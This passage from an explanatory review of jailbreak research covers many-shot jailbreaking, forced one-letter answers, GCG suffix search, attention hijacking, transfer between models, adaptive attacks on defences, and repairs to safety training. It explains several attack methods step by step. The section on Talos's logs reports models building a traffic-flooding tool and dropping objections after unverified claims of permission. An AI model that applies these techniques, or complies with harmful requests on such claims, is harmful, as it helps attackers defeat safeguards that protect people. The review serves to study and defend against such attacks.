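A model also continues patterns that run through a whole conversation. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then adds the real request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but 256 worked consistently across several kinds of harmful request.

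The effect grew predictably with the number of examples *n*:

−E[log P(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *Cn*⁻ᵅ + *K*.

The left side is the average negative log probability of a harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and *K* is the level that the curve approaches with unlimited examples. With invented values of 8 for *C*, 0.5 for *α* and 0 for *K*, four examples give a value of 4, or a probability of about 2 per cent. The probability rises to 37 per cent with 64 examples and 61 per cent with 256.

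Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, though two different processes could produce similar curves. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found the power law in Llama-3.1-8B.

If the link is real, the attack is hard to remove without damaging something useful. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful examples. Standard safety training made a harmful answer less likely at the start but did not reduce *α*. In the invented example, safety training that doubled *C* to 16 would raise the number of examples an attacker needs to reach 37 per cent from 64 to 256, but would not stop the attack. Training on examples of the attack also failed to prevent it when the attack was long enough. Schaeffer,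 a co-author, reports that changing the prompt before it reaches the model worked better, in one case reducing the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent.

### What the examples teach

The invented exchanges could teach a model only that the assistant always complies. Dai and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* by mixing answers to harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones. If that were all the model learned, both kinds of example should have had the same effect.

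Harmless examples had a different effect from harmful ones in all four models tested. With the number of harmful examples held fixed, adding harmless ones made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B comply less often with a final harmful request. It had no significant effect on OLMo-3.1-32B and raised compliance very slightly in gpt-oss-20b, which resisted the attack at almost every length. Llama and Gemma therefore seem to learn something closer to "this assistant answers harmful requests", and to treat answers to harmless requests as evidence against it.

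Training affects how a model responds to examples in its context. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo saved at different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless examples in the context made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but this effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation. Learning from preferred and rejected answers may have taught the model to distinguish being helpful from helping with harm.

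*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation of evidence, in which each example changes the odds between a model's harmful and harmless modes of answering. If the odds of the harmful mode start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, ten examples make the two modes about equally likely. The study found that more harmful examples, or a higher proportion of them, made attacks more successful on all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. But if every example doubled the odds, the attack would eventually strengthen much faster than a power law allows, so later examples presumably add less evidence.

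Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compare many-shot jailbreaking to fine-tuning on the harmful examples, except that the weights don't change. They tracked the activation at the end of the same harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as they added examples. With one example, the activation lay among those for harmful prompts. It moved steadily away as they added more, and with 16 it lay among those for harmless prompts. A prefill can't move this activation, because the prefill comes after the request. However, activations at the end of a prompt often reflect refusal more than harmfulness, so the model may still have represented the request as harmful.

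There is stronger evidence for the drift than for the theory. Chen and colleagues begin their derivation by assuming that the examples act like a step of training, which is the point in question. Their formula also averages over the examples, so adding examples increases the predicted drift only if the step size grows with the number of examples.

They also propose a defence that places one example of a refusal after the harmful request, and report that it substantially reduces attack success. They attribute this to an opposing shift in the request's activation. But in a model that reads from left to right, text placed after the request can't change the request's activations. A simpler explanation is that more recent examples influence the model more, as Dai and Patel found when they varied the order.

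### Forcing a one-letter answer

An instruction about format can also make refusal unlikely, even when the context contains no compliant text for the model to continue. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the questions were asked in open form, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10 per cent of them and Qwen3-8B about 1 per cent. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and they were about as accurate on the questions they refused in open form as on the rest.

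The instruction to reply with a single letter reduced the chance of refusal more than the list of options did. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, adding this instruction reduced the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. The effect was the same whether the instruction was in the system message or the user message.

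Part of this drop occurs because a model that follows the instruction to write only a letter can't also write the first word of a refusal. But the model's activations changed too. In Llama's layer 11, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused and below 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the level for harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues also estimated the likely next token at each layer. In open questions, the refusal word became gradually more probable from about layer 11. In multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while that of the refusal word stayed near zero.

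Removing ten attention heads that promoted answer letters raised the probability of the refusal word from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while removing random heads had almost no effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the recovery was small and did not occur in Qwen. A letter also reveals less than a full explanation, so a model could reasonably refuse less often when asked only for a letter. In either case, a high score on a multiple-choice test shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not that it would reveal that knowledge when asked an open question.

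### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a long stretch of text before it answers a request. The answer depends on that text as it would on a prefill, which is also why forged reasoning can be effective.

There is little direct evidence on attention. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 jailbreak attempts on Qwen3-8B. The 42 successful attempts had less attention on harmful words in the prompt, and more on harmful words in the reasoning, than the failures did. This is only a correlation. A model that is going to comply will discuss the task in its reasoning and refer back to it in the answer, so the attention pattern may be a result of compliance rather than its cause.

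Experiments on a much shorter kind of reasoning give causal evidence. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write a brief assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before they trained the model to use this format. A few words of written reasoning can therefore determine the rest of the answer, but the experiments don't show that a decision within thousands of words of reasoning would have the same effect.

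### Repairs as tests of the explanation

If safety is weak because it affects only the opening of an answer, training a model to refuse later in the answer should help. In the invented example, a model with a 10 per cent chance of switching to a refusal at each of the 20 tokens after "Yes" would finish the harmful answer only 12 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples that could begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and on ordinary requests, which were included to preserve its usefulness.

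| Attack | Success on original model | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's predictions also moved further from the base model's at later tokens, as intended, and its win rate on ordinary requests fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The gains against suffix and sampling attacks are more informative, because the training did not imitate those attacks. But the experiment covered only one model and compared the retrained version with the original, so extra safety training of any kind may account for some of the improvement. The suffix attack still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, and further training on harmful data could still undo the repair.

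Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation by protecting the opening of the answer during training. Training Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent, but only to 4.6 per cent when they added a strong penalty for changing its predictions of the first five tokens. In Gemma, the penalty reduced the rate after training from 81.6 to 1.9 per cent. This is good evidence that much of the model's safety depends on the opening, although a weaker penalty also applied to later tokens. Attackers who train a model on their own computers can leave the penalty out.

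Deng and colleagues instead adjusted the model at every token. They ran it normally, with its safety heads amplified and with its continuation heads amplified, then combined the resulting scores for each possible next token:

adjusted score = normal score + *α* × (safety score − continuation score),

where *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions, attack success fell from 58 to 10 per cent in Llama-2 and from 68 to 7 per cent in Qwen. Using random heads reduced it by at most five points, so the choice of heads mattered. The adjustment also made Qwen worse at following instructions, with its score on a standard test falling from 72.5 to 61.6 per cent. Training a copy of the model to imitate the adjusted answers avoided most of this loss. Deng and colleagues tested only this type of attack, on two 7-billion-parameter models.

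Ma and colleagues made use of shallowness by placing an explicit safety decision at the start of the answer. They used reinforcement learning to train models to make the right decision in conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request. Across five sets of such attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1 to 93.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Asking for the decision without training raised the share only to 66.3 per cent in Llama and 71.8 per cent in Qwen.

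The trained models also refused more harmless requests on XSTest, with refusals rising from 10.0 to 20.4 per cent in Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 per cent in Qwen. On the hardest of the five attack sets, only 58.5 per cent of Llama's replies and 75.2 per cent of Qwen's were safe. Because the reply follows the written decision, an attacker who can prefill the answer could probably write a decision to comply and get the model to continue from there.

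## Computer-optimised suffixes and images

A prefill works only if the attacker can write the start of the model's answer, which many chat services don't allow. Instead, the attacker can use a computer to search for a string that makes the model write a compliant opening itself when the string is added to the end of a request.

### How a suffix search works

The search needs a number to improve. For a request *x*, a suffix *s* and a target opening with the tokens *t*₁ to *tₙ*, the loss is

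*L*(*s*) = −log P(*t*₁ … *tₙ* | *x*, *s*),

so a lower loss means a more probable opening. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, chose openings that agree to help and restate the request. If the target were only a word of agreement, the search might find a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. If it were a complete harmful answer, the search would pursue one wording out of many that would do.

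Gradients are awkward to use here because a suffix consists of whole tokens. The software can represent each position as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with 1 for the token present and 0 for the rest. The gradient then estimates how the loss would change if another token's entry rose slightly. But the search has to swap whole tokens, and an estimate that holds for a tiny change can be badly wrong for a full swap.

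Zou and colleagues therefore use the gradient only to propose swaps. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), runs the model on a sample of promising swaps to measure the real loss, keeps the best one and repeats. Suppose the loss is 4.0, meaning the opening has a probability of about 2 per cent. Going by the gradient, swap A should lower the loss to 2.5 and swap B to 3.0, but the measured losses are 4.3 for A and 3.4 for B. The search keeps B, and the probability rises to about 3 per cent. To find a universal suffix, the search adds up the losses for many requests. It can also do this across several models, to make transfer more likely.

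GCG's success may depend more on testing candidates than on using the gradient to propose them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection and compared gradient-guided proposals with random ones. On Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded about 33 per cent of the time with random proposals and about 25 per cent with gradient-guided ones.

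### From 2023 to newer models and filters

Earlier automatic searches had often failed on safety-trained models. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98 per cent of them with Vicuna-7B and 84 per cent with Llama-2-7B-Chat. An older search method did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35 per cent on Llama-2.

Suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial ones. Counting a request as answered if any of several suffixes succeeded, the rates were 86.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent for GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent for Claude 2. (These are the figures in the paper's table; its text gives 53.6 per cent for GPT-4.)

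Such suffixes transfer much less well to newer models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 100 harmful requests, allowing 15 tries at each, with the models' reasoning switched off. Transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 99 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 15 per cent to GPT-4o and 2 per cent to Claude Sonnet 4. Without suffixes, 56, 7 and 5 per cent of the requests succeeded, respectively, so the suffixes did not help against Claude.

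Some optimised prompts still work. A related method that also uses a prompt template succeeded on 44 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but on only 9 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. The strongest attack that disguised the request succeeded on 60 per cent for Claude and 98 per cent for GPT-4o, but it had 36 tries per request.

Hofer and colleagues found a similar drop in agents. They selected injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. Success was 22 to 36 per cent on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2 per cent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, one copy of GPT-5 wrote readable injections and refined them against a second copy. These succeeded in about 5 per cent of trials, and at least one of four separate attempts worked on 30 per cent of the task pairs.

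A provider can also screen prompts before the model sees them. Luo and Han list filters based on perplexity, citing *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

The perplexity is 20 if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives each one a probability of 1 in 5,000. A string of unrelated word fragments therefore has a high perplexity, but so might some legitimate text, such as unusual code.

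Making a suffix readable seems to weaken some attacks. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a language model rewrote a half-finished suffix as coherent text before the search continued. This generally made attacks on refusal less effective, but suffixes that made a model answer in German still worked. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, 68.2 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's answers to test requests contained no refusal phrase, but only 31.8 per cent counted as harmful. The test was small, with one request from each of 22 categories.

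### One suffix and the refusal direction

The loss defines what the search optimises, but does not explain how the resulting string affects the model. Arditi and colleagues examined one successful suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran each of 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the activation at the last token aligned with the refusal direction.

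The alignment was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes, but it fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised suffix. The result with random suffixes shows that added length alone, which might have diluted the request, did not cause the drop.

Arditi and colleagues next looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction. When the optimised suffix was added, their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to refusal shrank.

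The researchers observed this with one suffix on one small model, and they did not move the attention back to see whether refusal returned. They also note that an earlier study found little change in a model's representation of harmfulness under such suffixes. Both results could be right, because harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals and a suffix might suppress only refusal.

### Attention hijacking

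Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. Although each suffix was optimised for a single request, most worked on more than 2 per cent of the instructions, and the best worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

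To locate the suffix's effect, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked selected later tokens from attending to the suffix. Almost every attack failed when they blocked the markers between the user's message and the answer. Blocking the answer's tokens only occasionally had an effect.

The suffix does more than produce the agreeable opening that the search rewards. Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves to test whether the markers matter only because they lead the model to write an agreeable first word. For most suffixes, blocking the route to the markers still defeated more than 60 per cent of the attacks.

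They also ran the test in reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each made up of one successful and one failed attack on the same instruction. Copying the attention outputs at the markers from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly. The suffix's influence on a handful of tokens is necessary for nearly all the attacks and enough for most of them, which fits the finding that safety training acts mainly on the start of an answer.

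The next step was to measure how much of the information reaching the markers comes from the suffix. In each layer, the attention output at the last marker is a sum of vectors, one from each token up to that point. If *Y* is the whole sum and *Y*ₛ is the part from the suffix, then

dominance of the suffix = (*Y*ₛ·*Y*) / (*Y*·*Y*).

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the instruction (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the instruction's is 0.25. The dominance scores of all tokens add up to 1. Unlike a raw attention weight, dominance also accounts for the size and direction of each token's contribution.

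Ben-Tov and colleagues call an unusually high dominance score "hijacking". Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including random text, formatting instructions and hand-written demands for cooperation. In successful attacks, the harmful instruction contributed very little.

Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 at layer 20 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The trend also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so it was not just a side effect of the model complying. However, the correlation leaves much unexplained, and the first and last layers showed no such relationship.

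The researchers then tried to strengthen hijacking by changing the search so that it also rewarded attention from the markers to the suffix. To try to suppress it, they left the prompts unchanged and, while the model ran, weakened the strongest 1 per cent of the attention links from the user's text to the markers by 90 per cent. The table gives the average share of requests on which a suffix from each search worked, and the success rate of a separate set of attacks with and without suppression.

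| Model | Ordinary search | Search rewarding hijacking | Attacks without suppression | Attacks with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |

Strengthening clearly helped on Gemma and Llama, but the gain on Qwen was smaller than the combined uncertainty of the two figures. Suppression reduced success by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4. The paper's text gives a factor of up to 10, which its table doesn't support. Scores on a knowledge test fell by at most one percentage point, and win rates in chat comparisons fell by at most about two.

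These interventions are good evidence that hijacking contributes to the attacks. They don't show that it is the only mechanism, since roughly a sixth to two fifths of the original success remained after suppression. Most of the detailed analysis also comes from a single model with 2 billion parameters. The method is promising as a defence because it doesn't require identifying which tokens form the suffix, but the tests used existing suffixes rather than ones designed to avoid it.

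### Why images are easier to optimise

Pixel values, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly. An image also has far more values to adjust than a suffix has tokens. Suppose an image has 100,000 values and a barely visible change to each lowers the loss by 0.00005. If the effects simply add up, the loss falls by 5. A fall from 5.5 to 0.5 raises the probability of the target opening from 0.4 per cent to about 61 per cent.

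According to Zou and colleagues, earlier attacks on models that accept images often succeeded by targeting only the first token of the answer. Doing the same in a text search is risky because the text it finds might override the original request entirely.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reported that optimised images usually broke the models they were built on but rarely any others. One possible reason is that images give the search so much freedom that it can exploit details peculiar to one model. Zou and colleagues found a similar problem with text. Transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of a search and then declined, even as the loss on the source models kept falling.

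Optimised images therefore mainly threaten models with public weights. Attackers of commercial models can use other methods, such as the in-context attacks that worked on GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5, which relied on harmful examples in the prompt rather than adjusted pixels.

### Why some attacks transfer

Researchers first tried to explain transfer in image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises several explanations. One is that different models learn the same fragile features, which are patterns that help with the task but can be disrupted by a small change. Another is based on the models' complexity and the similarity of their gradients.

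For language models, Ball and colleagues looked to the refusal direction. They built 10,000 suffixes on each of four older open models and measured the push of each suffix:

push = *a*·*r* − *a*′·*r*,

where *r* is the refusal direction, *a* is the activation at the end of the plain request and *a*′ is the activation with the suffix added. If *a*·*r* is 2.6 and *a*′·*r* is 0.4, the push is 2.2. They also measured how far the suffix moved the activation in other directions, and how similar in meaning the new request was to the one used in the search.

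In all four models, suffixes that pushed activations further away from refusal succeeded more often on new requests. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted little, and movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which helped in two models and hurt in the other two. But moving activations away from refusal will usually reduce refusals, so the finding doesn't explain why a suffix built for one request also moves them that way on another. Hijacking may be part of the reason, because the wording of the request matters less if the markers take most of their information from the suffix.

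Ball and colleagues also changed the search to favour a strong push. On Llama-3.2-1B, success rose from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent at the best setting, but fell below its original level when they rewarded push too heavily. This is some evidence that a stronger push causes more attacks to succeed, though the effect is small.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on one model. Push still predicted success for suffixes moved from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen-2.5-3B, but too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to show any pattern.

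In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose that an attack transfers between two models when they represent inputs in similar ways. To measure similarity, they gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which other prompts had the closest activations to each one. For example, if each model gives a prompt three nearest neighbours and two of them are the same, the models share two of four distinct neighbours, a similarity of 0.5.

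One study compared 20 open models on 33 kinds of jailbreak. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model tended to transfer to similar models, and no highly similar pair had weak transfer. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems to favour transfer without being required for it.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one on another's replies to harmless requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Existing jailbreaks and newly optimised suffixes both transferred better from the trained model to the one it imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, although the training also passes on style and typical openings. Training on replies from a third, unrelated model would have been a useful control.

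Shared representations may help explain why attacks tend to transfer better within a model family than across families. Injections optimised on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on other Qwen models and lost nearly all of it on most models from other developers. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), suffixes built on Mistral-7B never succeeded on Gemma models. Zou and colleagues similarly suggested that their suffixes worked well on GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

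Similarity between two models can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions, while suffixes can transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. How firmly the target model refuses must also matter. Stronger safety training could also explain some of the failures on recent commercial models, though outsiders can't measure how similar those models are internally to open ones.

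### Do unreadable and readable prompts work the same way?

Readable prompts can produce the same end result inside a model. Yeo and colleagues found that readable suffixes presenting a request as fiction or satire reduced the activity of refusal features by 72 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 35 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, a single word about fiction caused most of the drop, and suppressing the harm features as well made little further difference. The word and the harm features may act through the same route, or there may have been little refusal activity left to remove.

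Yeo and colleagues could not compare these suffixes with unreadable ones, because they found GCG ineffective on both models. Ben-Tov and colleagues did jailbreak both models with GCG, though the average suffix worked on only 2.1 per cent of requests to Llama.

Hand-written demands for cooperation had much lower dominance scores than GCG suffixes, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two. The difference may be one of degree, since starting a search from hand-written jailbreak text gave it a head start in hijacking. Role play also resembles hijacking in that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but mostly doesn't reach the markers before the answer.

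PAIR, another readable attack, seems to work differently. The model complied while the refusal direction was still active, whereas the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied suppressed that direction. Readable prompts therefore don't all work through one internal mechanism that unreadable prompts could share. Applying hijacking suppression to role play and PAIR would test the overlap. If role play depends on the same links to the markers as GCG, weakening those links should restore refusals for role play, as it does for GCG, and probably do less against PAIR.

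## How jailbreaks are found, and whether success can be predicted

An attacker can find a jailbreak without knowing why it works. Researchers studied prompts that had already succeeded to work out most of the mechanisms described so far. This gives some support to the common view that attackers build jailbreaks ad hoc, but it leaves open whether anyone can predict which attacks will succeed.

### Discovery without a theory

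People find jailbreaks mainly through trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as creative and notes that experts routinely do better at it than automated attacks.

Automated search replaces the expert's judgement with a score. A program sends candidate prompts to the target, scores the answers and bases its next candidates on the prompts that scored best. In one attack that Nasr and colleagues used, a language model rewrites the most successful prompts over many generations. In another, reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it writes better prompts. Neither method requires understanding what happens inside the target. A gradient-based suffix search uses the target's weights, but only to make a chosen opening to the answer more probable.

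A model can also attack another model through conversation. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026) used reasoning models to get harmful answers from other models in this way. Reasoning seems to make the attacker more effective. When the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, the same instructions led to only 4 of 900 target answers earning the highest harm score.

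Some attacks start from a theory, but these are exceptions and come from researchers who were testing explanations. Wei and colleagues designed prompts to exploit competing objectives, Ye and colleagues forged reasoning to exploit role confusion, and Ben-Tov and colleagues searched for suffixes that hijack attention.

Attackers also do better when they know how a defence works, though they can often succeed without knowing. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes any of the same tool calls, MELON treats them as the result of an injected instruction. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat this defence 76 per cent of the time without information about it, and 95 per cent when given its full design.

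### Random combinations and expert choices

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured how far an attacker can get by combining known techniques at random. It collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Each attack used one of 23 ways to present the request, plus extras such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. This gave more than 100 million possible combinations.

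The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had chosen. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per area first and dropped those that failed on more than half.

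| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the choices to any of these models, so experience with other attacks was a good guide to what would work. The five techniques the expert favoured most relative to random selection all raised success in the random trials, while five the expert left out had almost no effect or lowered it.

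Random trials also showed where each model was weak. Across the ten combinations of area and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. An attacker could therefore use random trials to predict where a more skilled attack would do well, without knowing why.

The costs are what the random search spent on queries, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They don't include the labour of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) cautions that the figures are for an attacker who already has the toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a newcomer would pay.

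### Three hundred tries at one per cent

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

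In practice, tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but 300 tries at each request will break only that one. If every try at every request had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the average would be the same, but 300 tries would almost always break a given request.

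Published results fall between these extremes. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write different suffixes for 104 harmful requests. Averaged over six target models, the attack succeeded on 33 per cent of requests with one try, 60 per cent with 10 and 79 per cent with 100. If every try had an independent 33 per cent chance, about 98 per cent of requests would have succeeded by the tenth. The easy requests presumably succeed early, so later tries are made on the harder ones that remain.

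Repeating a refused request word for word helps even less. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

Changing the prompt adds less than it seems to if the new version relies on the same trick. In a second, more elaborate estimate of costs, Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in both. An attack that uses techniques A, B and C shares two of four with one that uses B, C and D, an overlap of 0.5. For *n* equally successful attacks, the effective number of distinct ones is

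*n*² / (sum of the overlaps between all pairs, including each attack with itself).

Ten attacks in which each pair overlaps by 0.5 count as about 1.8 attacks (100/55). The second method changes the estimated costs but not the order of the models.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from a refusal and write a better prompt next time. But a long series of failures may alert the provider's security staff.

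The lower limit on cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also follows from the arithmetic of repeated tries. If 0.3 per cent of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Finding none in 1,000 suggests that the true share is smaller. The limit applies only to the kind of attack sampled, and Timm and colleagues left out attacks that revise a prompt in response to the target's answers. Those attacks cost more to run but can be especially effective against well-defended models.

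### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues showed that testing defences with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. They adapted an attack to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. For two defences that use extra wording to keep a model on the user's task, the adapted attacks raised the success rate to over 95 per cent, from as low as 1 per cent with a benchmark's standard attacks.

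Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. In a selected set of cases, each case had at least one successful human attacker, while automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours people because it pools their efforts. The automated attacks were also given plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defences can fail, but not how little computing power is enough to break them.

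Safeguards can still make attacks much slower. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (December 2025) that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen for some models from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributes this increase to investment in safeguards. A model's capability was a poor predictor of its resistance, accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.097).

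### What attackers write in practice

Real attackers often use much simpler methods than the ones researchers study. In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research group, Talos, analysed prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI coding tools. Most often the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate encoding.

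Many attackers said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described the work as part of a hacking competition or a programme that pays people to report bugs. Some split a project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions, or put a note granting permission into files that the model would read later. One group built a platform that described every action in neutral verbs, so its requests contained little that would trigger a refusal.

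In one case, an attacker with little programming knowledge asked a model for a tool to flood websites with traffic, claiming to be testing protection for a home network. The model built the basic tool before it began objecting repeatedly. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. In another case, a model described a bulk email campaign as close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the sender claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users of the sender's website.

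In these logs, a false claim of permission was sometimes enough, but we can't tell how often such claims work, because Talos doesn't report what share of requests the models refused and could study only attackers who left their logs behind. Most of the requests concerned software and security work, which has many legitimate uses. A plain claim of permission might be much less effective for someone asking about chemical weapons.

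Better recognition of harm would solve only part of this problem. A company testing its own network and a criminal pretending to own that network can send the same words. Unless the model or the service around it can check who owns the network, the model has to refuse some honest users or help some dishonest ones.

### Predictions from human psychology

Psychologists have studied for decades what makes people agree to requests, and their findings give testable predictions about models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, flattery and shared identity. They asked three reasoning models for help making regulated drugs, and for each principle they compared a prompt that used it with a control prompt of similar length and tone.

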